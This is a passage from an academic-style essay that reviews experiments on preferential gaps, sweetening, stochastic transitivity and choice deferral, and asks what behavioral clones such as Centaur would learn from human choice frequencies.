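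In *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012) had 22 male Caltech students choose between lotteries for real money, and excluded one whose choices were erratic. Each student first made 160 choices between a 70% chance of about $20 and a 30% chance of a prize that varied from $30 to $80. The researchers used these choices to estimate how large the varying prize had to be for that student to pick each lottery half the time.

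In the second task, the student looked at the two tuned lotteries and a third one for eight seconds. One of the three then disappeared, and the student had two seconds to choose between the remaining two. Sometimes the third lottery was an improved version of the safer one, with a better chance of winning and a larger prize. Its prize was still smaller than the riskier lottery's, so it was not better than that one in every respect.

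Soltani and colleagues studied how the third lottery affects choices between the other two, so their analysis left out the trials in which the third lottery stayed on the screen. Those are the trials that test sweetening, and He and Natenzon report the frequencies. People chose the improved lottery 95% of the time against the safer lottery and 78% against the riskier one. They chose a worsened version of the safer lottery 4% of the time against the safer lottery and 33% against the riskier one.

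Log-odds make these results easier to compare. If people split evenly before the change, the log-odds afterwards measure its effect. The last column of the table gives the effect against the unlike option as a percentage of the effect against the original. It would be 100% for an indifferent chooser and 0% for someone whose hard choice the change did not affect.

| Change | Changed option picked over its original | Changed option picked over the unlike option | Share of the effect that remains |
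|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly larger rectangle | 85% | 67% | 41% |
| Improved lottery | 95% | 78% | 43% |
| Worsened lottery | 4% | 33% | 22% |
| Bonus on the Paris trip (invented) | 95% | 52% | 3% |

The intermediate values are unlikely to be due to chance. By the sample-size formula used for the Paris and Rome example, about 21 independent choices are enough to distinguish 78% from 95%, and about 23 are enough to distinguish 78% from 50%. The students made thousands of choices, though choices by the same student are not fully independent.

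However, the design probably exaggerated the response to the improvement. A student choosing between the improved lottery and the riskier one had just seen the plain safer lottery, which was worse than the improved one in every respect. Soltani and colleagues found that seeing such an inferior lottery makes people more likely to pick the one that beats it, even after the inferior one has disappeared. Seeing a superior lottery had the opposite effect. Both effects were modest, but if the students had seen only two lotteries at a time, the 78% and the 33% would probably both have been closer to 50%.

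### A sweetening of two cents

Jerome Busemeyer found a much weaker response in an experiment published in 1985, which Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) describe in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, a review of research on consistency in choice. Participants chose, for real money, between a gamble that paid zero on average and a sure amount, which was either a loss or a gain of one cent. The gamble's outcomes were normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 cents in the low-risk version and 50 cents in the high-risk version.

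Replacing the sure loss with the sure gain sweetens the sure option by two cents. Against the low-risk gamble, this raised the frequency of taking the sure amount from 25% to 70%. Against the high-risk gamble, the frequency rose only from 44% to 50%. The increases of 45 and 6 points are close to the invented traveler's 45 and 2. In log-odds, the effect against the high-risk gamble was 12% of the effect against the low-risk one. The comparison differs slightly from the traveler's because the easy choice here was against a low-risk gamble instead of the original sure loss, but people would clearly rather gain a cent than lose one.

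Busemeyer's explanation, developed with James Townsend, is that choice probability depends on the average difference in utility divided by the standard deviation of that difference, which is the same form as the moderate utility model. If the errors are normal and utility is proportional to money, the frequencies imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 cents in choices with the low-risk gamble and 13 cents in choices with the high-risk one. The ratio is nearly 8, not far from the ratio of 10 between the gambles' own spreads.

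Both options paid only in money, so participants did not have to weigh different kinds of value, as they would when choosing between law and poetry. Someone who cared only about the average payment would always have had a clear best choice, but a wide spread of outcomes was enough to hide most of the improvement.

### How small the improvements were

The improvement in such a test has to be mild. Two cents is small compared with a gamble's standard deviation of 50 cents. The inmates missed the difference between the rectangles 15% of the time even when the shapes were similar, so that difference was also small.

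The improved lotteries are a less convincing case. The third lottery's prize could differ by up to 30% from that of the nearest tuned lottery, and its chance of winning could be as high as 85%. An improved version of a 70% chance of $20 could therefore be an 85% chance of $26. That would raise the average payment from $14 to about $22, which is a much larger improvement than adding a bell to a bicycle.

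Large improvements also inflate the last column of the table. Once people nearly always pick the improved lottery over the original, the only exceptions are mistakes, and improving the lottery further can't raise that frequency much. But it can still lead people to pick the improved lottery over the riskier one more often. The 43% in the table may therefore overstate how much of a very small improvement's effect would remain.

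A similar experiment with 108 students at Dartmouth College produced data that could test this. Spitmaan, Horno and colleagues (2019), in *Combinations of low-level and high-level neural processes account for distinct patterns*, changed the third lottery's prize and its chance of winning by 5%, 15% or 30%. Like Soltani and colleagues, they analyzed only the choices between the two tuned lotteries. In their control condition, the third lottery should have stayed available in about 40 trials for each of 60 sets of data, or about 2,400 choices. Sorting these by the size of the change would give a rough curve for growing improvements. It could show, for instance, whether people still strongly favor a lottery improved by 5% over the original, while the improvement barely affects their choices against the riskier lottery.

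### Violations of strong transitivity in other choices

Many other experiments tested strong stochastic transitivity without sweetening an option. Every single-score model must satisfy this condition. Rieskamp and colleagues report how often triplets of options violated it in several experiments. Clyde Coombs and Dean Pruitt found violations in 25% of triplets of monetary gambles in 1961, and a year later Betty Griswold and Duncan Luce found them in 26% of triplets of gambles for cigarettes. In 1971, Rumelhart and Greeno asked people which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour, and 46% of the triplets violated the condition.

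These counts are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose people like three options equally, so every true frequency is 50%. In a finite sample, the recorded frequencies will still differ a little by chance. A quarter of triplets will form a cycle. In the rest, the frequency that strong transitivity requires to be the largest will be the largest only a third of the time. Strong transitivity will therefore appear to fail in up to three quarters of triplets, even though the true frequencies satisfy it.

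The kind of triplet that fails is more informative than the count. Barbara Mellers and Karen Biagini reanalyzed several sets of data in 1994 and found that violations depend on how easily people can compare the options. Rieskamp and colleagues illustrate this with three gambles that pay about the same on average:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 29% | $3.00 |
| B | 5% | $17.50 |
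| C | 9% | $9.70 |

Rieskamp and colleagues converted ratings of how strongly people preferred one gamble into frequencies, which were 59% for A over B, 72% for B over C, and 51% for A over C. Given the first two frequencies, strong transitivity requires at least 72% for A over C, and moderate transitivity requires more than 59%. Taken at face value, the figures violate both. A moderate utility model couldn't reproduce them, but a policy that processes both options together could.

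Such exceptions seem uncommon. Mellers and co-authors wrote in a 1992 review, which He and Natenzon quote, that choices often satisfy weak and moderate transitivity, with a few exceptions, but frequently violate strong transitivity.

Mellers and Biagini explain the three gambles without appealing to the difficulty of the hard comparison. They argue that when two options are similar in one respect, people give more weight to the respects in which they differ. B and C have similar chances of winning, so the larger prize makes B look much better than C. For the trips, this would mean that the bonus counts for more between two trips to Paris, where it is the only difference, than between Paris and Rome. The pattern could then arise because people overvalue the money in the easy comparison.

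Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, instead argue that two options are easier to compare the more features they share and the closer one comes to being better in every respect. Their measures predicted both errors and inconsistency in experimental data on choices between pairs. A sweetened option is easy to compare with its original on both counts, since it shares nearly all the original's features and is no worse in any respect.

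### Pooled choices and repeated choices

Soltani and colleagues tuned the lotteries to each student, which reduces but does not remove the risk that an even split only reflects opposite tastes pooled together. The researchers aimed for a frequency of 50%, but individual students could be some way from it. In the second task, most students did not pick the two tuned lotteries equally often.

Differences between students would have to be very large to explain the whole result. Suppose each student follows a single-score model in which the improvement adds 2.94 to the log-odds, enough to turn 50% into 95%. Suppose also that half of the students lean towards the safer lottery and half lean equally far towards the riskier one. If the two groups pick the safer lottery 80% and 20% of the time, students overall will pick its improved version over the riskier lottery 91% of the time. For that figure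 to fall to 78%, the groups would have to pick the original safer lottery 94% and 6% of the time. Leanings that strong are unlikely after the tuning, so most of the weakened response must come from something else.

Without tuning, we can infer much less about individuals from an even split. Rieskamp and colleagues report that when people choose twice between the same two gambles with similar average payments but different risks, they change their choice about 25% of the time. Someone who picks afresh each time with even odds would change half the time. We would expect a 25% rate from someone who picks a favorite about 85% of the time. In an experiment by John Hey, 53 participants made the same 100 choices in each of five sessions and changed an average of 11% of their choices between the first two. Individual rates ranged from 1% to 21%.

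Researchers can partly avoid pooling by asking one person the same question many times. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) revisit Tversky's 1969 lottery experiment, in which eight students each chose 20 times from each of ten pairs of lotteries. Tversky selected these students from a group of 18 because a pretest suggested that their preferences would be intransitive.

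With 20 choices, an observed frequency of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Tversky concluded that five of the eight students significantly violated weak transitivity. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne later corrected his test and found that only one student did. With newer methods, the count is three.

Sweetening can have a larger effect than the violations Tversky was looking for. If one student's true frequencies matched the pooled ones, about 20 choices per pair would almost be enough to distinguish that student's 78% from both 95% and 50%. An experiment the size of Tversky's could therefore test whether individuals show the weakened response, as long as the researcher first finds two options that the person chooses equally often.

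Ranyard and colleagues also report evidence on whether changing moods explain varied choices. For about a quarter of participants across four replications of Tversky's experiment, other researchers found strong evidence against any mixture of complete rankings. An older reanalysis by Regenwetter and colleagues was more favorable to mixtures. However, the replications used lotteries from a set that Tversky had designed to provoke intransitive choices. The frequencies of 50%, 95% and 78% in the sweetening test are still compatible with a mixture.

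### What a clone of these choosers would record

A policy that reads both options and learns the students' frequencies correctly will pick the improved lottery over the riskier one 78% of the time. Like the students, it will respond to the improvement, but less than when it chooses between the improved lottery and the original. Researchers therefore can't expect a faithful clone of these students to ignore the improvement completely.

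A single-score model distorts these frequencies less than those of the invented traveler. If it trains on equal numbers of choices for the three pairs, the best fit is:

| Comparison | Students | Single-score fit |
|---|---|---|
| Safer lottery picked over riskier | 50% | 43% |
| Improved lottery picked over safer | 95% | 88% |
| Improved lottery picked over riskier | 78% | 85% |

Each frequency is off by about 7 points, compared with 15 points for the invented traveler. The average loss per choice increases by about a quarter as much as it did for the traveler, so a developer who compares models by overall loss would be even less likely to notice that the single-score model misses part of the pattern. As with the traveler, the model predicts a nonexistent preference for the unlike option and overstates the effect of the improvement in the hard comparison.

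### The argument from the rectangles

The frequencies for the rectangles resemble those for the lotteries, but two rectangles either have the same area or one is larger. An inmate might not know which, but areas have no further relation that would correspond to a preferential gap. The inmates still responded much less to the extra area when the shapes were different. Difficulty of comparison is therefore enough to produce the pattern without any incomparability.

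This argument holds even though the data are pooled across inmates. Perhaps half of the inmates consistently overestimated tall rectangles and the other half wide ones, so that no individual was close to an even split. The pattern would then come from differing biases instead of wavering judgment, but it would still have arisen without a preferential gap.

Fishburn's cut-off method, which ignores options that people rarely pick, shows that the pattern can easily mislead. With a cut-off of 0.3, the method ignores the 15% of choices in which inmates picked the smaller of two similar rectangles, but keeps the 33% in which they picked the smaller of two unlike ones. If the judgments are treated as preferences, the method then finds a gap between two rectangles of exactly equal area, where there can't be one. Applied to the improved lottery with the same cut-off, it ignores the 22% of choices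 in which students picked the riskier lottery, and so classifies them as indifferent between the two tuned lotteries, although there might be a gap.

Frogs violate strong transitivity too. He and Natenzon cite a 2015 study in which Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan recorded hundreds of mating decisions by female túngara frogs, which choose males by their calls. The calls differed in attractiveness and speed. The frogs chose call B over A in 63% of trials and A over C in 84%, but B over C in only 69%. Strong transitivity requires that last figure to be at least 84%. The study did not test sweetening, but it suggests that a weakened response in hard comparisons does not depend on reflection about conflicting values.

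Someone who believes in preferential gaps can accept all this. The rectangles show that the pattern isn't sufficient evidence of a gap, but they don't show that every hard choice between careers or cities is a failure to discern a true order. With a ruler and enough time, the inmates could have identified the larger rectangle every time. A traveler can also take more time and learn more about Paris and Rome. If the bonus then starts to decide the choice, difficulty caused at least part of the earlier insensitivity. If it still makes almost no difference, the traveler may have a gap, or a complete preference that further thought doesn't make easier to discern.

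## Experiments: what people do when they need not choose

In the experiments on rectangles and lotteries, participants had to pick one option even if they would rather not have. Other experiments let people put off the choice, select several options, ask for a random draw, or say that they can't rank them. These responses can distinguish people whose forced choices look alike, though most could have explanations other than a preferential gap.

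### Selecting several options or none

Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, tried to identify strict preference, indifference and gaps in individuals' choices. An earlier version, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), describes the design in detail. The 282 participants saw 50 menus, each with two, three or four bundles of gift cards worth £20. Half of the participants had to select one or more bundles from every menu. The other half could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

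At the end, the experimenter drew one menu at random to determine payment. Participants made a final choice from it. They received that bundle with their full cash endowment if they had selected it earlier, and with less cash if they had put off the choice or had passed over that bundle. Those who had selected the whole menu kept the full cash but got one of its bundles at random. Selecting the whole menu was therefore harmless for an indifferent person, but someone with a favorite bundle risked getting a worse one.

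Gerasimou compared each person's 50 decisions with three models. A utility maximizer has no gaps and selects every option that is at least as good as all the others. The other two models allow gaps. In one, people select every option that nothing else on the menu beats. In the other, they select an option only if it is at least as good as all the others, and defer if there is none. Slips aside, the models predict the following for the trips, if the bonus does not close the gap:

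| Menu | Indifferent between the cities | Gap, selects whatever is unbeaten | Gap, defers without a best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, Rome | both | both | defers |
| Paris with bonus, Paris | Paris with bonus | Paris with bonus | Paris with bonus |
| Paris with bonus, Rome | Paris with bonus | both | defers |
| all three | Paris with bonus | Paris with bonus and Rome | defers |

If people defer whenever there is no best option, a single comparison of Paris with Rome reveals the gap. If they instead select every unbeaten option, a person with a gap will select both cities, and so will an indifferent person. The bonus can then tell them apart only if it is too small to make the person with the gap prefer Paris.

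About 55% of participants were close to one of the models. Utility maximization fitted 33% best, and the models with gaps fitted 22%. The earlier version measures fit slightly differently but finds nearly the same totals, and its shares depend heavily on whether people could defer. Among those who had to choose, utility maximization fitted 46% best and a model with gaps 9%. Among those who could defer, the figures were 24% and 33%. Since both groups came from the same pool of students, the difference probably comes from the option to defer. Some people in the forced group who looked like utility maximizers would probably have deferred if they could.

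Models with gaps have more chances to fit, because there are 4,683 ways to rank six bundles without gaps and more than 200,000 with them. To guard against this, the analysis broke ties in favor of utility maximization. It also counted a model as fitting only if it exactly matched a person's 50 decisions after at most 10 of them were changed. None of 100,000 simulated sets of random choices in either condition could be made to fit with fewer than 18 changes.

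A model with gaps fitted 57 people best, and 36 of them were indifferent between some bundles and had gaps between others. This is the most direct evidence here that the distinction between gaps and indifference describes something in people's behavior. But the models contain no random errors that grow with the difficulty of a comparison, so the experiment did not test whether such errors explain the behavior better than gaps do.

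### Saying "I don't know"

Another approach is to ask people directly. In an online experiment, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022, *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*) gave 639 people pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. Participants could rank either gamble above the other, rank them "exactly the same", or say that they didn't know how they ranked them.

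To give people a reason to answer carefully, the researchers fed the answers into an algorithm that estimated each person's preferences and used the estimate to choose a gamble for them. The algorithm ignored any question answered with "I don't know", so people who were unsure could avoid distorting the estimate with an arbitrary answer.

Of the participants, 39% said at least once that they didn't know, and those who did said so about three times in 50 questions. Participants as a whole said they didn't know in only 2.1% of comparisons with one reference gamble and 3.3% with the other, and reported indifference in 4.5% of comparisons with each.

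People used "indifferent" and "don't know" differently. When the experiment offered two identical gambles, 93% called them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. People tended to say they didn't know when the gambles were further apart, which Nielsen and Rigotti measured as distance on a chart with one payoff on each axis. For the first reference gamble, the average distance was 4.7 dollars when people reported indifference and 6.3 when they didn't know. For the second, the averages were 6.0 and 9.2 dollars.

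One of the consistency checks resembles sweetening. If a person can't rank a gamble against the reference, they should not rank a second gamble that pays more than the first in every case below the reference. When participants ranked such an improved gamble, 87% of their rankings matched this prediction. That figure leaves out the cases in which they still didn't know, so it doesn't show that they remained undecided after the improvement. When participants had initially said they were indifferent, the figure was 89%, so the check doesn't distinguish a gap from indifference.

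Of the people who had used the answer, 75% said they did so because they didn't know which gamble they preferred, and 17% because they didn't know how to compare the gambles. The more common reason could apply to someone who has no preference or to someone who has one but can't tell what it is.

A further treatment with 200 new participants makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. In one question, both gambles paid $14 for anything but a verb, and each paid a different unknown amount for a verb. 36% of participants said they didn't know, while 51% called the gambles the same. When the researchers wrote the payoffs as awkward formulas containing unknown amounts, about half said they didn't know. People evidently say they don't know when they lack information or face difficult arithmetic, not only when they fully understand both options and still have no ranking.

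When Nielsen and Rigotti repeated the main experiment with known probabilities, 37% of participants still said at least once that they didn't know. Uncertainty about the word of the day was therefore not the main reason people gave this answer in the original experiment. The result suggests that they were unsure how much risk they wanted to take. They may have had no settled attitude to risk, or they may have found it hard to apply the one they had.

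The same participants also answered every question with only the two rankings available. In 14% of the cases where they had freely ranked one gamble above the other, they now reversed that ranking. Nearly everyone (95%) did this at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest such reversals reveal gaps people are unaware of.

Occasional slips could account for most of these reversals. If people give the wrong answer 7.6% of the time, independently on each occasion, their two answers to the same question will disagree in 2 × 0.076 × 0.924, or 14%, of cases. Over the roughly 45 comparisons that a typical participant ranked, almost everyone would reverse at least once. But reversals were most common in the questions that other participants said they couldn't rank, which evenly spread slips would not explain. Either preferential gaps or errors that become more frequent as comparisons get harder would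 explain this pattern.

### Leaving the choice to chance

A person who sometimes chooses Paris and sometimes Rome may be varying on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva found that people often switch when they face the same choice between lotteries repeatedly, and that some will pay a small sum to have the choice made at random. People switched more often when the comparison was hard. If an experimenter pays for only one of many repeated choices, alternating between the options works like tossing a coin.

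This gives a fifth explanation for the frequencies 50%, 95% and 52%, besides arbitrary picks, differing or changing tastes, and errors of judgment. Suppose a person chooses the probability p of going to Paris. Let Δ be how much more Paris is worth to them than Rome, and c how much they like to leave this particular choice to chance. They maximize

V(p) = pΔ + c p(1 − p), which gives p = 1/2 + Δ/(2c)

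as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. If the cities are equally good, the person picks each half the time. If the bonus is worth 1 unit and c is 25, it raises the probability of Paris to 52%. In a choice between the two Paris trips, there is no point in hedging, so c is 0 and the person always takes the bonus, apart from slips. They rank every possible value of p, so they have no gap at all.

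Such a person should be willing to pay for a coin toss. If Paris and Rome are equally good, tossing a coin is worth c/4 (6.25 units) more than going to either city for certain. A person who picks arbitrarily because of a preferential gap has no such reason to pay.

Cettolin and Riedl used this difference in a 2019 experiment described in *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025). Participants compared a bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of colors to lotteries with a known chance of winning. They could take the bet, take the lottery, or let chance decide between them.

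Raising the lottery's chance of winning is a sweetening. An indifferent person might let chance decide at one probability, say 40%, but should take the lottery at 41%. Someone who lets chance decide at every probability from 35% to 45% is insensitive to the sweetening, which could be because they have a gap or because they like to hedge. Cettolin and Riedl therefore measured how much people would pay for the random draw, and treated a range as evidence of a gap if the person would pay nothing. That inference is weaker if some people enjoy hedging a little but would not pay for it. Agranov and Ortoleva later found wide ranges for lotteries with known probabilities, but left open whether gaps or a taste for mixing caused them.

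Halevy and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on payment for the draw. Participants consider two bets about which of two shapes is larger, one on the left shape and one on the right. For each bet separately, they state the range of lottery winning probabilities within which they would accept an even draw between the bet and the lottery. They may also mix the two bets in any proportion.

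Suppose someone states a range of 45% to 55% for both the left bet and the right bet. If they have complete preferences, they like an even draw between the left bet and a 54% lottery at least as much as the lottery itself, and the same goes for the right bet. If they also like to hedge, they should accept an even mixture of these two draws in place of the lottery. Half the time, that mixture gives them the 54% lottery. The other half, it gives them the left or right bet with equal odds, which wins 50% of the time whichever shape is larger. They would therefore be giving up a 54% chance of a prize for a 52% chance of the same prize. Someone who merely can't rank the bets against the lottery has not accepted that trade.

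Many of the participants' choices fitted the standard model, in which people have precise beliefs and complete preferences. Even very general models of complete preferences with a taste for hedging often failed to fit the rest. Halevy and colleagues conclude that random choice comes from indifference, hedging and preferential gaps, and that the same person may show more than one of these.

Their result also complicates the argument from the rectangles. The areas have an order, but people may still have a preferential gap between bets on them. Difficulty in judging a fact could then cause a preferential gap rather than be an alternative explanation to one. Such a gap should disappear when the person can measure the rectangles with a ruler, whereas a gap between law and poetry might not.

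### Options that are nearly equal

Random choice may also indicate only that the options are close in value. An experiment by Butler (2000) found that people reverse their choices between lotteries more often when their preferences are weak. This is compatible with the finding that people can't rank gambles with very different payoffs, since such gambles may be worth almost the same. The moderate utility model predicts that choices are most erratic when the options are close in value but unlike each other.

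Response times are consistent with this account, but also with others. In the experiment with gift cards, people took about 6 seconds when they selected one bundle and longer when they selected several. Those who took longer overall also chose less consistently. With the gambles, "I don't know" was the slowest answer, at 10.5 seconds compared with 8.8 for a ranking, though the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Hesitation could reflect a small difference in value or a conflict between values that the person can't weigh against each other.

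Some people may also call two options equally good when the difference is too small to matter. Nielsen and Rigotti point out that exact indifference should in theory be rarer than incompleteness, yet participants reported it more often. Many of them may have taken "exactly the same" to mean "near enough". Such indifference can remain after a small sweetening. A traveler might ignore $1 when comparing Paris with Rome because the cities seem about equally good, and still take the dollar when choosing between two otherwise identical trips to Paris. These choices would look like those of someone with a preferential gap. Asking people directly helps, since the traveler would say that the cities are about the same, while someone with a gap would say that they can't compare them.

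### Whether putting off a choice shows a gap

*Choice, deferral, and consistency*, by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment with real goods in which people who could defer at a small cost generally chose more consistently when they did choose. A model in which people defer when they lack a best option explained their behavior better than one with complete preferences. The gift-card experiment replicated the finding about consistency. Of the people who deferred at least once, 20% made perfectly consistent choices otherwise, compared with 5% of those who could have deferred but never did.

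This suggests that people defer where they would otherwise choose erratically, but it doesn't show why those choices are hard. Someone who skips a menu because the bundles are nearly equal, or because they expect to make a mistake, will also look more consistent on the remaining menus.

Several details of the gift-card experiment count against laziness as the explanation for deferring. No one could leave in the first 50 minutes, and people often had to scroll to the bottom of the list to reach the button for deferring. They deferred in about 12% of menus with two bundles but only 4% of menus with four, although the larger menus took more work. Before deferring, they spent about 13 seconds on menus with four bundles and 6 seconds on menus with two, so they apparently looked at the options.

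But deferring cost little, because the reduction in cash applied only if the experimenter later drew that menu, a 1 in 50 chance. If the reduction had been £1, deferring would have cost 2 pence on average and would probably have spared the person the decision altogether. Even someone who could have worked out which bundle they preferred might have deferred at that price.

Participants may also have deferred to gain time. They received no new information about the bundles, but they could keep thinking about them. Halevy and colleagues list unstable preferences, a wish to stay flexible, a liking for randomization and the effort of learning as rival explanations in experiments of this type. They add that Costa-Gomes and colleagues reported some evidence that participants were learning their own preferences during the experiment.

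Paying to defer a choice is also an unreliable sign of a gap. A person who is sure that more thought will never settle the choice between Paris and Rome gains nothing by waiting, and might as well pick now and keep the money. Paying makes more sense for someone who expects to find out which trip is better. A person with a gap may still pay, because they dislike choosing without a reason or hope to find one. An experiment could test this by offering the same choice again a week later, with more information and no charge for having waited. People who only needed time should then choose readily, while people with a gap may go on deferring.

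### Training a clone on richer answers

People who differ in these experiments can have identical frequencies when they must choose. Consider three people who each take Paris with the bonus over Rome 52% of the time in forced choices, and who match on the other two pairs as well. One has a gap, one likes to leave the choice to chance, and one judges the trips afresh each time with large errors. They might respond as follows if they were free to answer as they liked:

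| Person | Forced to choose | Free to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has a gap and picks arbitrarily | Paris with bonus 52% | often says "I can't compare them" |
| Likes to leave it to chance | Paris with bonus 52% | asks for a random draw |
| Judges afresh with errors | Paris with bonus 52% | picks a city, Paris with bonus 52% of the time |

Behavioral cloning on the forced choices gives all three the same policy, and a larger network or longer training can't recover a difference that the records don't contain.

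The remedy is to record when people defer, select both or say that they can't compare two trips, and to let the policy give those answers too. As with two options, the log-likelihood is highest when the policy's probabilities match people's frequencies, so an unrestricted clone would learn to give each answer as often as people do.

A developer can easily lose this information. Suppose the person with the gap answers 100 times, saying "I can't compare them" 40 times, choosing Paris with the bonus 31 times and Rome 29 times. If the developer discards the 40 answers that don't name a trip, Paris with the bonus has 31 of the remaining 60, or 52%, and the clone learns the forced-choice policy again. Counting each discarded answer as half a choice for each trip gives nearly the same figure, 51%.

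The amount of data a clone would need depends on where the data come from. At the average rate for the two reference gambles, 2.7%, a set of 10,000 comparisons would contain about 270 "I don't know" answers. If only 1% of the comparisons involved a sweetened option, about three of those answers would come from such comparisons, far too few to show whether people still hesitate after an option is improved. Even if all 639 participants answered the same question, a rate of 2.7% would mean about 17 such answers, and the estimated rate would have a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points.

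Gambles for money may be a poor place to look for preferential gaps, since both options pay in the same currency. People deferred in 12% of choices between two bundles of gift cards, over four times as often as with the gambles. A researcher could get more examples by finding pairs that many people can't rank and then offering sweetened versions of those pairs. The clone would need training on ordinary pairs too, or it would learn to defer far more often than people do.

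The cloned policy would also need data on which answers people could give. In the gift-card experiment, 71% of those who had to select something selected every option on a menu at least once, compared with 60% of those who could defer. Some people probably select everything when they can't decline to choose, so the answer "both" may mean indifference on one form and hesitation on another. If a developer pools records from the two forms without labeling which form each came from, the policy will learn an average of the two response patterns.

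A clone's rare answers can disappear under greedy choice, where a program always takes the most likely answer. If the clone gives "I can't compare them" a probability of 12%, the program never gives that answer when another is more likely. Pooling different people's choices can have the same effect. If 12% of people always say that they can't compare Paris and Rome and everyone else has a favorite, a clone that doesn't know whose choices it is imitating will never hesitate under greedy choice. If its input included each person's earlier answers, it could learn to hesitate for the people who do.

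## Fitted models and language models: what their choice frequencies show

Researchers have fitted many models to large datasets of forced choices, usually to predict choices rather than to look for preferential gaps. Some are directly relevant here because they predict how much harder one comparison is than another.

### Calculating difficulty from the options

The moderate utility model divides a difference in utility by a distance, but leaves open how to calculate the distance. Shubatt and Yang's *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), a revised version of their paper on similarity, calculates it from the options' features. The utility difference between two options is the sum of their differences in value on each feature, so advantages and disadvantages offset each other. The distance is the same sum with every difference counted as positive.

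Dividing the first sum by the second gives a ratio r. It is 1 when the better option is at least as good on every feature, and close to 0 when large advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel. In the model, a chooser gets a noisy impression of which option is better, and the impression is more reliable when r is larger. The probability of picking the better option is

P = (1 − κ) − (0.5 − κ)(1 − r)^γ

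where κ is the error rate when one option is at least as good in every respect, and γ sets the shape of the curve. With κ = 0.05 and γ = 1, this simplifies to 0.5 + 0.45r. Suppose Paris and Rome each have attractions worth 11 units that the other lacks, and the bonus is worth 1 unit:

| Comparison | Utility difference | Distance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picked over B | 0 | 22 | 50% |
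| A+ picked over A | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| A+ picked over B | 1 | 23 | 52% |

The second row would show 95% for a bonus of any size, because the difference and the distance shrink together. The model therefore produces the choice pattern expected from a preferential gap for any small sweetening, even though its chooser has complete preferences and values the two cities equally.

Shubatt and Yang tested the model on choices between phone plans, between lotteries, and between payments at different dates. Their own experiments on phone plans and payments produced more than 66,000 decisions, and they took over a million decisions about nearly 10,000 pairs of lotteries from earlier studies. They then compared how much of the variation in choice rates across problems each model explained. The rival models in the table add psychological detail to the utilities and use ordinary logit errors.

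| Choices between | Best rival model | Variance explained by rival | Variance explained by difficulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone plans | relative thinking | 34% | 36% |
| Lotteries | cumulative prospect theory | 59% | 72% |
| Dated payments | hyperbolic discounting | 79% | 89% |

Prospect theory and hyperbolic discounting give each option one number, so with logit errors they are single-score models. For lotteries and dated payments, letting the noise depend on the pair of options improved predictions more than refining the score did. Relative thinking is not a single-score model, because the weight it gives a feature depends on how far apart the two options are on that feature. It predicted phone plan choices about as well as the difficulty model, and combining the two raised the variance explained to 42%. The difficulty model fitted made-up lottery data less well than prospect theory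 did, so its advantage did not come from being able to fit anything.

The phone plan experiment matters most for interpreting a gap. Participants chose plans for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and they earned more by picking the cheaper plan. One plan was always cheaper, but the choice could still resemble the one between law and poetry because one plan might have a lower monthly fee and the other a lower price for data. When one plan was better in every respect, or close to it, people changed their answer to a repeated question about 5% of the time. When the trade-offs were largest, they did so more than four times as often, and the relationship held after Shubatt and Yang controlled for the difference in cost. The rectangles experiment showed that difficulty can weaken the response to an improvement when there is a true order, and the phone plan experiment shows that trade-offs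 between features can cause that difficulty.

For lotteries and dated payments, the model captured over 90% of the variation that a flexible benchmark, which included a neural network, could predict. A model could do that well and still predict rare sweetened pairs badly. The fit also describes an average chooser, so it can't show which individuals have preferential gaps.

### Centaur

A neural network can learn how difficulty affects choices without a formula for it, if the training records contain the effect. A prominent example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices. Training raised the probability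 of the responses that people gave, not of the rest of the text, so it was behavioral cloning.

Binz and colleagues held out 10% of participants for testing. The average negative log-likelihood of these people's responses was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for a set of specialized psychological models. These figures correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the actual responses. Centaur predicted responses better than the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in some experiments unlike any in its training data, including a logical reasoning test.

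These scores don't show whether Centaur responds to a sweetening as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), an article on how to interpret Centaur's performance, treats a negative log-likelihood of 0 as perfect prediction of every human choice. But a clone that matches people's choice frequencies exactly can't reach 0 if their choices vary. Over equal numbers of the three comparisons, a perfect clone would score 0.53 for the traveler whose choices show the mark of a gap and 0.36 for the indifferent traveler. The second score is lower only because the indifferent traveler's choices are easier to predict.

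Errors on rare pairs also barely change the average. Centaur's gain of 0.14 nats per response over Llama is about a hundred times the 0.0013 nats that the single-score model lost in the earlier calculation, so Centaur could have achieved nearly all of that gain without learning the pattern.

Centaur's design allows it to learn the pattern, because its input includes the descriptions of both options together. The input also includes everything the participant did earlier in the session, so Centaur can learn to distinguish someone who always takes Rome from someone who picks afresh each time. Some evidence suggests that it learns such differences. In a task where some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever has worked, Binz and colleagues had Centaur generate whole sessions from its own previous choices. Like the human sessions, these included both strategies and mixtures of them, rather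 than all resembling the average person.

No study seems to have trained a model to copy human choices and then run a sweetening test on it. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on likelihoods, simulated behavior, response times and brain activity, but their main results don't include tests of sweetened pairs or stochastic transitivity.

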